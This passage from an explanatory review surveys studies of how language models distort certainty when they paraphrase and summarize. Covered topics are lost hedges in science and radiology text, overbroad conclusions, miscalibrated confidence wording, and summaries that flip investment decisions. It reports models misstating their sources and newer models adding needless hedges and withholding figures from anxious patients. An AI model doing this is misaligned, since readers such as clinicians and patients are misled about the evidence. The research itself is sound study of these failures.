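| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
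| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

In both fields, three of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano did so only in radiology, and Llama made radiology sentences less certain more often than it made them more certain.

When models rewrote scientific findings as news, some turned tentative evidence into a discovery. One paper reported that its studies "provide evidence that" growth factors could make an amputation wound regrow tissue. In the versions by Claude Haiku, Gemini and Qwen, scientists or researchers "have discovered" this. GPT-5.4 nano kept the original phrase and had the lowest rate of lost hedges on this task.

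The 75 percent figure includes any detectable shift in either direction, and most of the shifts are slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only "clearly" answers, between 4.3 and 15.6 percent of news rewrites shifted. Four of the five models still raised certainty 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as they lowered it.

Belem and colleagues ranked the scientific findings by certainty and compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50 to 75 percent of the least certain findings, but the models lowered the certainty of only 20 to 50 percent of the most certain ones. A hedged sentence has more room to become certain than a confident one does, but Claude Haiku and Gemini also strengthened about 20 percent of the findings that were already confident. In one Gemini paraphrase, "we show" became "our analysis proves".

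Compression explains part of the effect. Shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain, as one would expect if models save words by dropping hedges. But several models also raised certainty in about 45 to 55 percent of news rewrites that were within one word of the source's length. Belem and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between whether a model would endorse a claim if asked and whether it strengthened that claim.

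They then tested larger models on the news task. Claude Opus 4.7 shifted the certainty of 55.7 percent of findings, compared with 74.8 percent for Claude Haiku, and Gemini 3.5 Flash shifted 69.5 percent, compared with 75.3 percent for Flash-Lite. A bias toward certainty is common in these models, but the full GPT-5.4 didn't show it. It shifted 46.1 percent of findings, slightly more than the nano version, but it lowered certainty in 31 percent and raised it in only 15.1 percent.

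### Whole documents

Belem and colleagues extended the test from single sentences, which readers seldom ask to have paraphrased, to 500 scientific abstracts and 800 complete findings sections from X-ray reports. The judge matched each claim or sentence to its counterpart before comparing certainty. Models changed the certainty of 15 to 25 percent of the claims in abstracts, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. In the X-ray reports, they changed the certainty of only 2 to 5 percent of sentences. Nobody has checked this longer version of the judge against human readers, so these figures are less reliable than those for single sentences.

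Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, measured the same thing in hospital documents without a judge model. They used word-matching rules to find 9,184 medical findings in 1,200 documents, each with a marker such as "no evidence of", "likely", "possible", "unclear" or "rule out". Three models, GPT-OSS 120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, then wrote handoff summaries for clinicians and plain-language versions for patients.

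Between 33 and 55 percent of the findings survived the rewriting. Of these, 34 to 46 percent kept their original level of certainty, 38 to 45 percent became definite statements with no marker of uncertainty, and only 1 to 2 percent became more hedged. The matching rules are crude and may have missed hedges in unfamiliar words. More than a third of the findings were flat denials such as "no pneumonia", so the rates do not describe hedges alone.

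The gap between 2 to 5 percent and about 40 percent comes partly from what each team counted. Belem and colleagues counted every matched sentence in an X-ray report, and most of those are plain descriptions. Du and colleagues counted only findings with a marker. The second count is more relevant to decisions, because a physician still has to decide what to do about a "possible" finding.

Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the level of certainty in short passages, and it was right 78 percent of the time. It was weakest at telling "probable" from "possible". So the model could usually recognize a hedge that it would have dropped while summarizing.

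### Rewriting a rewrite

A hospital could easily produce a chain of summaries in which one model condenses a radiology report into a discharge summary and another condenses that into a referral letter, with each model receiving only the previous version. Belem and colleagues simulated a simple chain by having each model paraphrase its own output over five passes, and compared every version with the original.

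Nearly all the distortion of scientific findings came in the first rewrite, while the distortion of radiology sentences kept growing with each one. Claude Haiku had raised the certainty of 20 percent of the radiology sentences after one rewrite and 40 percent after five. The share with lowered certainty hardly changed, and stayed under 15 percent for every model except Llama.

Some hedges disappeared in stages. In one chain, "there could be" small collections of fluid around the lungs became "may be present" and then "are present". In another, an opacity that "could represent an early pneumonia" became an infiltrate "suggested by" the image, then one "evidenced by" it. Each change is small enough that someone comparing a version only with the previous one might accept it.

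Belem and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that radiology sentences may have kept drifting partly because they have more hedges to lose, 4.84 per 100 words against 1.54 in the scientific findings. The first pass still had the largest effect. If each pass had strengthened 20 percent of the sentences not yet strengthened, 67 percent would have been stronger after five passes, rather than the actual 40 percent.

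### Claims that become too broad

A summary can keep every "may" and still overstate a finding, by applying it to more people or more situations than the researchers studied. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for this in 4,900 summaries by ten models released between 2023 and early 2025. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did at least one of these things:

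- It described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It reported a result in the present tense, which extends it beyond the people in the study.
- It recommended an action.

Twenty of 100 human-written medical abstracts drew broad conclusions. Asked simply to summarize the same abstracts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet drew broad conclusions in 31 summaries, DeepSeek in 46, ChatGPT-4o in 65 and Llama 3.3 70B in 89. Across all their tests, Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between the three Claude versions and the original abstracts.

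Their examples of overgeneralization vary widely in importance. One trial found that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 wrote that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. This summary omits the doses, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index, the last of which would matter to a physician choosing a drug partly for weight loss. DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a sentence about weight-loss surgery and cancer, which would hardly change anyone's decision.

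Grammatical features are useful to count because people can agree on them. Agreement between coders in this study ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect, far higher than the agreement among Belem and colleagues' participants about certainty. But the count does not show how much a change matters. Peters and Chin-Yee also took the original text as the standard and did not ask whether a broader claim might have been justified.

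### How often people inflate findings

Journalists and press officers overstated science long before language models did. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research that found media coverage inflated around 30 percent of scientific findings. Their own judge detected a shift, up or down, in 23.9 percent of human-written news sentences about the same 397 findings, compared with 44.3 to 75.3 percent of the models' news rewrites.

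That comparison probably makes the journalists look better than they were. Belem and colleagues kept only findings with a news sentence that human raters scored as a close match in content, which would tend to exclude the loosest reporting. The journalists also had other sources and aims, while the models had only one sentence and an instruction. Belem and colleagues call the comparison a check on magnitude, not a controlled test.

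Peters and Chin-Yee made a closer comparison. They had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarize 100 medical articles that experts had already summarized for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for physicians. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a broad conclusion. The odds that a model's summary contained one were 4.85 times the odds for an expert's summary.

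An odds ratio sounds larger than the difference in frequency it describes. For example, ChatGPT-4o drew broad conclusions from 65 of 100 abstracts, while the original authors did so in 20. That is about three times as many, but the odds are more than seven times as high. The comparison with *Journal Watch* also left out Claude, the family with the fewest overgeneralizations. It is fair to conclude that several popular chatbots of 2024 and early 2025 were much less careful than specialists writing for specialists. It is still unclear whether they were less careful than a university press office, which has reasons to exaggerate.

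### Instructions and settings

The simplest remedy is to tell the models not to distort the findings. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the science prompts, one after another: to preserve the meaning, to avoid inventing content and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, the distortion rate fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent for paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 percent for news. The last instruction also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common.

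Averaged over many findings, the models no longer exaggerated, but about 40 percent of individual rewrites still differed from their sources. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average, which does not help a physician reading one patient's report.

Du and colleagues got similar results when they told models to keep hedged statements hedged. Among the findings kept in handoff summaries, the share stated with the right level of certainty rose from about 44 percent to between 56 and 63 percent. In the versions for patients, it reached only 43 to 48 percent.

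When Peters and Chin-Yee told some models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet drew fewer broad conclusions. More specific requests partly worked, and this one may have failed because it did not mention scope or certainty.

Findings conflict on the effect of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable next word, which is called greedy decoding. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 percent lower at 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend the low setting. Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding increased certainty distortion by 9 to 20 percent, mostly by making text more certain. The two teams used different models, tasks and measures, so both may be right. Lowering the temperature to get narrower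 claims could therefore make the claims more confident.

### Newer models that add hedges

The most recent models can make the opposite error and add hedges. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, gave twelve models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and asked for revisions that would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra softened 38 percent of the papers' claims, by weakening them or limiting them to the tested settings, and retracted another 7.9 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12 percent and retracted almost none. GPT-4o, from 2024, softened 15 percent.

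The request mattered as much as the model. When Liao and colleagues asked only for a polish, none of the twelve models added unsupported qualifications. When they asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, without mentioning review, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 added as many as they did for peer review, and GPT-6 Astra added about 80 percent as many. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, by contrast, asking for accuracy led chatbots to make bolder claims.

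Two doctoral students checked GPT-6 Astra's changes against the full papers and found that its retractions mostly corrected overstated claims. Most of the qualifications it added, though, gave a careful reader nothing useful. Liao and colleagues studied revision rather than summarizing and used a model to classify the changes, but their results suggest that whether a rewrite overstates or understates certainty depends on the model and the wording of the request. If the water company's duty manager asked for a brief that would stand up to scrutiny, needless qualifications might lead her to keep the intake open when she should close it.

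### From wording to a verdict

Readers often respond to confident wording, but neither Belem and colleagues nor Du and colleagues asked anyone to make a decision from the rewritten text. Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) did measure a verdict in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, but it came from another language model.

One study collected 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about medical topics such as cancer treatment and vaccines, and rated 64 as "fake", meaning false or misleading in a way that could harm health, and 10 as "real". A language model then classified each video from its title, its description and either the full transcript or a compressed version. With full transcripts, the model missed 1 of the 64 fake videos. With summaries by Qwen2, a small model, it missed 32, so summarizing flipped the decision on at least 31 videos.

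Part of this was a general shift toward answering "real". The classifier judged 5 videos real when it had the full transcripts and 40 when it had the summaries, and the number of real videos it recognized rose from 4 of 10 to 8 of 10. It also became worse at telling the two groups apart, with the correlation between its verdicts and the labels falling from 0.52 to 0.21.

The summaries contained proportionally fewer words of certainty as well as fewer tentative ones, so more confident wording does not explain the change. They lost conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "kind of" and "I feel that", and gained a few formal ones, such as "probably". Emotional and social language also became rarer, while institutional and technical terms became more common. Wake and colleagues suggest that the summaries turned a rambling, emotional talk into coherent, authoritative prose, without the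 cues that had shown what kind of talk it was.

The sample is small, with only ten real videos, and one author labeled all of them. The summarizer was also weak by the standards of 2026. But a judge that checked only for raised certainty could have rated many of these summaries as faithful, even though they reversed the classifier's verdict on almost half of the fake videos.

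## Confident wording: how models choose it and how readers respond

Suppose the duty manager's brief contains the sentence "A fouled probe probably caused the alarm." The "probably" could come from the engineer, whose records show that seven of ten similar readings came from a fouled probe. Or the model could have added it because half of the engineer's report was missing from the file and it was guessing what the engineer had concluded.

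When a model's summary of an engineer's report hedges, the manager can't tell from the sentence whether the doubt is the engineer's or the model's. She can settle the model's doubt in a minute by opening the report, but only the laboratory can settle the engineer's, and in that case she has to weigh closing the intake against waiting. A sentence without a hedge is just as ambiguous, because "A fouled probe caused the alarm" could be the engineer's firm finding or just the way the model writes.

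Belem and colleagues compare a source with its rewrite, which only tests whether the rewrite keeps the source's level of confidence. Most research on models' own confidence uses question answering, where researchers know the right answers. For summaries, this evidence is indirect, though the same models write both summaries and answers.

### Scoring words against outcomes

To check whether a model's wording is calibrated, researchers first decide what number each phrase stands for, usually by asking people. They then sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The usual score is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap weighted by the size of the group:

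ECE = Σ (n/N) × |confidence − accuracy|

Suppose a model makes 100 statements. In 40 of them it uses "almost certainly," which readers take to mean 90 percent likely, and 32 of those statements (80 percent) are right. In the other 60 it uses "possibly," which readers take to mean 40 percent likely, and 30 of those (50 percent) are right. The gap between readers' estimates and the model's accuracy is 10 points in both groups, so the average gap, weighted by group size, is 0.10.

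Suppose the model had written "probably" in all 100 statements and readers took it to mean 70 percent. Since 62 of the 100 were right, the error would be 0.08. The score improves, but readers can no longer tell which statements to doubt. Researchers therefore also report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer is worded more confidently than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.65 for the model that uses two phrases and 0.5, the same as chance, for the model that uses one.

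Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, applied both measures to a range of models. They paid online workers to rate the confidence of thousands of hedged sentences, and trained a small program on such sentences to score new ones. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4 had a calibration error of 0.54 and an AUC of 0.62 when it answered normally. When the researchers told it to hedge where it was uncertain, the error fell to 0.20 and the AUC rose to 0.82. Claude evidently had some information about which of its answers were weak, but its ordinary wording reflected little of this. The same instruction did little for GPT-5, whose error stayed at 0.47 while its AUC rose from 0.50 to 0.53.

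These scores understate how much readers differ. Tao and colleagues discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from the average, which left 12,762 of 50,000. They acknowledge that one reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30 percent confidence and another 70 percent.

### From a known probability to a word

A summarizer often has the seemingly easier job of describing a probability someone else has worked out. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested nine models on this using simulated forecasts about floods, cancer, drug reactions, bets, restaurants and the northern lights. Each forecast was a list of 100 probability estimates, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, scattered around a central value. The model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain",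 and one of seven for how certain the forecast was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

To compute their main calibration score, the researchers take pairs of forecasts that the model described with different phrases and find the share in which the stronger phrase went with the higher number. The score doesn't depend on how people read the phrases. If a model calls forecasts of 25, 55 and 85 percent "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely", all three pairs are in order and the score is 1. If it swaps the last two phrases, two of the three pairs are in order and the score is 0.67. The researchers then reduce the score of a model that leaves phrases unused. A model that uses only three of the seven has its score multiplied by log 3 / log 7, or 0.56.

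GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood and chose the same phrase every time it saw the same forecast. Its phrases were also close to published definitions, with an average error of 8 percentage points. The other eight models scored between 0.18 and 0.78. Most of them still chose their phrases fairly consistently, so a hospital that tested only for consistency would miss their lower scores.

No model scored above 0.40 on the certainty of the forecast, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models mostly used "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain". Scores did not improve when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave the models the central value and a measure of the scatter, which left them nothing to calculate. The difficulty therefore seems to lie in choosing the words.

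The certainty test was harsh, though. For an event with a chance of about 50 percent, the standard deviation of the forecasts ranged from about 1.6 to about 7 percentage points. A careful person might call all of these forecasts fairly certain, and would score lower for never writing "completely uncertain". When the researchers scored the phrases against the variance of the forecasts instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood. A brief from such a model could give a good idea of how probable a spill is but a poor idea of how well founded that estimate is. This second quality, analytic confidence, mattered to officials in Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiment.

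### Do a model's hedges follow its own confidence?

A model might use hedges differently from people but still consistently. If it always used "perhaps" when it was 90 percent confident, a regular reader could learn what the word meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency with 13 models and 11 sets of questions.

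One study measured a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the model the same question several more times and calculating the share of new answers that did not contradict the sentence. If eight of ten new answers did not contradict it, the confidence was 0.8. For each hedge, the study then averaged the confidence of all the sentences that contained it.

Within one set of questions, these averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with an error of 0.08 to 0.16. When Liu and Cohan applied them to a different set, the error was 0.12 to 0.29. An error of 0.2 might mean that "probably" goes with 80 percent confidence on trivia but 60 percent on medical questions.

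The hedges also differed little from one another. Most models seemed to rank them in a stable order across tasks, but much of that stability came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When the researchers left out sentences with no hedge, the correlation between rankings on different tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B. Larger models used each hedge more consistently, but their hedges were closer in meaning.

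Readers can therefore take a hedge from these models as a sign of some doubt, but should not infer much about a model's confidence from its choice of "possibly" over "probably". However, Liu and Cohan had the models answer briefly, with at most one hedge per sentence, so longer text might carry more information. Their measure also counts a model as confident when it repeats the same mistake every time.

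### What "likely" means to models and to people

A summarizer also has to interpret the probability words in its source, which early models could hardly do. In *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, Sileo and Moens (2022) tested whether models could choose which of two phrases fitted a situation. GPT-2 chose correctly 46 to 50 percent of the time, while two researchers scored 90 to 97 percent.

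*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared how GPT-4 and 123 survey respondents interpreted 17 probability expressions. The medians matched for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even", but GPT-4's answers differed significantly from people's for 12 of the 17 expressions. For "likely", the medians were 15 points apart.

Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, tested four chatbots in March 2025 with simulated patient questions. The next table shows some of their results for calm questions about mild conditions, as rounded percentages. The figures for people come from an earlier meta-analysis, and the official ranges from the European Commission's rules for describing how often a medicine causes a side effect.

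| Word | People | Official range | ChatGPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Grok 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10 | 0.01–0.1 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Unlikely | 18 | none | 18 | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Possible | 43 | none | 25 | 56 | 14 | 26 |
| Common | 59 | 1–10 | 39 | 66 | 25 | 17 |
| Likely | 72 | none | 68 | 74 | 67 | 68 |
| Usual | 75 | none | 51 | 50 | 53 | 15 |
| Very likely | 84 | none | 77 | 90 | 83 | 79 |

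All four chatbots interpreted "likely" and "unlikely" much as people do, but their interpretations of "possible" differed widely. "Possible" was also the most variable word in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), which compared 19 models on 11 expressions. A model that replaces "possible" in a radiology report with a number or another word may therefore substantially change the probability the report conveys, and the change will depend on which model the hospital uses.

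"Common" and "rare" cause a different problem because medicine leaflets use them in a technical sense. A side effect listed as "common" affects at most 10 percent of patients, but the chatbots put it at 17 to 66 percent. This is closer to lay usage than to the official definition, so a chatbot's explanation of a leaflet may confirm a patient's misunderstanding.

Chatbots often gave no number when Jackson and colleagues first phrased the questions as an ordinary patient might, using 800 prompts for each chatbot. ChatGPT-4o gave no numerical interpretation in 93.5 percent of cases, Gemini in 93 percent, Grok in 76.1 percent and Claude in 30.9 percent. The odds of getting no number were 3.25 times as high when the condition was severe and 4.63 times as high when the question sounded anxious. Claude gave no number for 42.8 percent of anxious questions, which implies about 19 percent for calm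 ones if the two kinds were equally common.

Withholding a number can be prudent, since "possible" has no fixed value. But Jackson and colleagues point out that patients tend to prefer numbers, and that anxious people are more likely to look for health information online. Anxious wording also made the answers 69 percent longer. So the patients who most needed to know whether a risk was 2 percent or 40 percent were more likely to get extra text instead of a figure.

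Jackson and colleagues required chatbots to give a number, and severity or anxious wording significantly changed that number for 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and word. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave the models the probabilities and had them choose phrases. They found no consistent difference between high-stakes and low-stakes topics.

### What confident wording does to readers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well readers can detect a model's confidence from its text. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers calculated the model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, but participants saw only the text.

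One group of 122 read explanations in the models' usual style. Participants generally overestimated how often the models were right and could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.59 or 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. The usual style gives readers few clues about whether an answer is right. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), an experiment with hedged, neutral and definitive answers, used ordinary model output as its neutral version because that output lacked words such as "might" and "possibly".

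Steyvers and colleagues had the models rewrite their explanations for the other 179 participants, so that each began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence rose with each step, for all three models and for both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Readers were also more confident after long explanations (a median of 115 words in one version of the experiment) than after short ones (34 words), and least confident after a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, so padding a brief could make a reader more confident in it without good reason.

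Readers can become more confident in their own judgments when a model sounds confident. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), which had 1,364 participants, people became more confident in their own answers after seeing a model's, most clearly when they also saw the model's stated confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a smaller effect in about 200 people, who rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI expressed high certainty and 5.6 when it expressed low certainty.

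Changes in readers' behavior are harder to summarize because the tasks differ so much. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", participants had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. Tao and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can make people's answers more accurate.

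In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a national security experiment, people could change an answer after seeing advice from an AI. Those who had done best in a practice round switched about 20 percent of the time when the researchers described the AI as highly confident and 16 percent when the researchers described the AI as less confident. Those who had done worst in practice switched at about the same rate either way. Confidence labels seem to have mattered most to the people best able to judge the advice, though the four-point difference is modest.

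### Whether hedging makes readers ignore good answers

If hedges lower trust, a model that hedges often may lead readers to discard correct information. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, an experiment on logic puzzles with 184 participants. The AI expressed its confidence as a score instead of in words. Participants tended to accept high-confidence recommendations even when they were wrong, and low or miscalibrated confidence made them reject correct ones. Participants also found the system more useful when its confidence was high, which gives companies that sell such systems a reason to leave out hedges.

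In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the researchers knew which of an AI partner's statements were wrong and added hedges only to those. Acceptance of the wrong statements fell from 59 to 34 percent. Acceptance of the right statements fell from 79 to 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. If 80 of 100 statements are right and the five-point drop is real, readers would accept five fewer wrong statements and four fewer right ones. That is worthwhile if acting on a wrong statement does far more harm than ignoring a right one, but not if the reverse is true. If 40 of the 100 statements were wrong, readers would accept ten fewer wrong ones and three fewer right ones.

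Those hedges were perfectly placed, which no model can manage. The same experiment let the AI hedge according to its own uncertainty. Hedging a correct statement made readers think the statement was less likely to be right. Acceptance of wrong statements that the AI failed to hedge rose from 56 to 62 percent. Readers may have taken the absence of a hedge as a sign that the AI had checked. The objection therefore holds for hedges scattered at random or added to everything, but is much weaker for hedges that track errors.

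### Matching the wording to the accuracy

Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if a model's stated confidence matched its internal confidence. They kept only the responses in which a participant had happened to see wording that matched, such as "I am not sure" on an answer in which the model had little confidence. In this subset, readers gave better-calibrated estimates and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

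Participants' own answers did not improve, however, because they had learned when to doubt the model but didn't know enough to do better themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33 percent of cases, and the model would have been right in 39 percent.

Fregosi and colleagues, by contrast, found that well-calibrated confidence scores raised accuracy by 20 percent. The results probably differ because people can work through their logic puzzles unaided, whereas the earlier study asked about specialist subjects. The manager cannot test the river herself, but unlike someone answering a multiple-choice question on an unfamiliar subject, she can wait for the laboratory or phone the engineer. A well-placed "I am not sure" helps her decide when that is worth doing.

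Calibrated wording would therefore help, and researchers have tried several ways to produce it. The simplest is to tell the model to hedge when uncertain, which worked well for Claude Sonnet 4 but poorly for GPT-5. Tao and colleagues also retrained Qwen3 8B on 8,000 example answers whose hedges matched how consistently the model answered each question. On one set of everyday questions, with no special instruction, the model's calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.28 and its AUC rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On the harder SimpleQA, its calibration error fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

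Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the model alone and rewrite its answers:

1. The system estimates the confidence behind an answer, for instance from how confident it sounds or from how often the model gives the same answer when asked 20 times.
2. It corrects the estimate using a batch of questions with known answers. If answers that sound 80 percent sure are right half the time, the target becomes 50 percent.
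3. It looks up phrases that convey the target confidence in a prepared list.
4. A second model rewrites the answer with the help of those phrases.

The correction in the second step is the relabelling that Richardson recommends to forecasters, applied to words instead of numbers. Across five models and three sets of questions, the rewriting cut calibration error by 12 to 62 percent on average, depending on how the system estimated confidence and which questions it had learned from. It also helped when the system was tested on a set of questions it had not learned from.

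Three small language models, rather than human readers, judged how confident the rewritten answers sounded. Yeh and colleagues checked the models' judgments against human ratings from Tao and colleagues, but nobody has shown that people rely on the rewritten answers more wisely.

Summaries raise a further difficulty, because a summary can be right about what the report says or about what happened. Suppose the engineer wrote that a fouled probe was the probable cause, and the model is 95 percent sure that it has read this correctly. If the system counts a sentence as right when it matches the report, it may word the sentence to express 95 percent confidence, changing "A fouled probe probably caused the alarm" to "A fouled probe almost certainly caused the alarm". The manager would then mistake the model's confidence in its reading for the engineer's confidence in the cause. To avoid this,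 the brief needs to state the two separately, for example by giving the engineer's estimate of 70 percent in one sentence and any doubt about the file in another.

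## Lost caveats and omissions: company filings and a simulated road accident

A summary can state every claim with the right level of confidence and still mislead by omitting a fact that changes how readers would interpret the others. For example, the reassuring brief about the water intake included the normal reading downstream but left out the warning about cold water. Someone checking it for lost hedges or false statements would have found nothing wrong.

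Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, measured how often summaries change a decision and how much of the change comes from losses of this kind. They used company disclosures, which are long, full of qualifications and written for people deciding whether to own a share. They say a summary has "information fidelity" if it leads to the same decision as the source.

### Twenty bullet points per document

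The sources came from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large American firms, and covered the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. They included 300 extracts from quarterly filings, each containing the section where management explains the results, and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss the results with investors.

A language model summarized each source in exactly 20 bullet points, about 4 percent of the original length. Its prompt asked for the 20 most important facts, one per bullet. Lee and colleagues tried four summarizing models, and the flip rates below are for GPT-5.4 mini.

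A second model played the investor. It read a text and gave three probabilities for the company's shares over the next quarter: "bear" for a loss of more than 5 percent, "bull" for a gain of more than 5 percent and "neutral" for anything in between. The label with the highest probability counted as its decision. The researchers told it not to use anything outside the text, including the share price and its prior knowledge of the company. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 each played the investor and read every text three times, and the researchers averaged the three readings.

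Each decision model did this once for the full source and once for the summary. The flip rate is the share of documents for which the two decisions differ. Because a flip rate ignores changes in belief that stop short of a new decision, Lee and colleagues also computed the total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the changes in the three probabilities:

TVD = ½ × Σ |p(summary) − p(source)|

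It measures how much probability has moved between labels. An example with two invented companies shows how much it can differ from the flip rate.

| | Bear, neutral, bull from the source | Bear, neutral, bull from the summary | TVD | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 0.10, 0.46, 0.44 | 0.10, 0.43, 0.47 | 0.03 | Neutral becomes bull |
| Company B | 0.05, 0.15, 0.80 | 0.15, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.30 | Bull both times |

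Company A's summary barely changed the investor's beliefs but reversed the decision, whereas Company B's summary changed those beliefs ten times as much without affecting the decision. The duty manager's case was like Company A's, because a brief moved her estimate of a spill only slightly, but just past her threshold.

### How many decisions changed

The summaries changed 31.5 percent of the decisions on filings (about 95 of 300) and 24.9 percent of those on earnings calls. Some of these changes reflect the investor model's own inconsistency, since its decision also changed for 7.0 percent of filings (21 of 300) and 5.7 percent of calls when it reread the full source. The average TVD for filings was 0.153 with summaries and 0.050 with rereading.

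All four summarizing models flipped decisions at more than twice the rate of rereading, but they did not flip the same ones. Any two models led to the same decision on only about three quarters of the documents. Some pushed toward bearish verdicts and others toward bullish ones, so these results don't suggest that summarizing generally makes readers more or less alarmed. However, an investment firm that uses one model for all its briefs might lean the same way on many shares at once, and would have trouble noticing without a second model to compare.

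### The facts that went missing

To see what the summaries had lost, Lee and colleagues had a model break each source into individual facts and sort them into three kinds. A headline fact carries the main signal, such as "sales rose 12 percent". A context fact affects how a headline fact should be interpreted, such as "most of the rise came from one large order". Boilerplate is background, such as a description of the company's offices.

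Context made up 25 percent of the facts in the filings and 9 percent of those in the summaries. The loss was smaller for earnings calls, which are shorter, so more of each call fits into 20 bullets.

Lee and colleagues then took the summaries that had flipped a decision, put the missing context facts back and ran the investor model on them again. For filings, this restored the original decision in 37 percent of cases. Adding the same number of boilerplate facts or random facts instead restored it in 16 to 19 percent. For calls, context facts restored it in 33 percent of cases, and boilerplate or random facts in 19 to 27 percent.

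Almost any addition reverses a sixth or more of the flips, so the effect specific to context is about 20 percentage points for filings and 6 to 14 for calls. More than 60 percent of the flips on filings remained even with the context restored. The labeling also favors the result somewhat, because the labeling model was instructed to call a fact "context" only if removing it would make an investor read a headline differently. Facts chosen this way should matter more than filler, but the experiment is still useful because it estimates how much they matter and shows that summarizers drop them first.

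The omissions are partly due to the request, which allows only one fact per bullet. The model has to use a whole bullet for each caveat, which leaves less room for headlines. Longer summaries helped only a little. When Lee and colleagues varied the length from 5 to 40 bullets on a subset of 150 documents, beliefs moved less with longer summaries, especially between 20 and 40 bullets, but the flip rate stayed well above the rate for rereading.

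### Asking for context and auditing rival summaries

The second prompt helped much more. It kept the limit of 20 bullets but asked for "decision-relevant" points instead of single facts. It told the model to give each number with the comparison that made it meaningful, such as last year's figure or the company's own forecast. It also told the model that the summary would be used to make a bear, neutral or bull judgment, and asked it to preserve the direction and confidence of the source.

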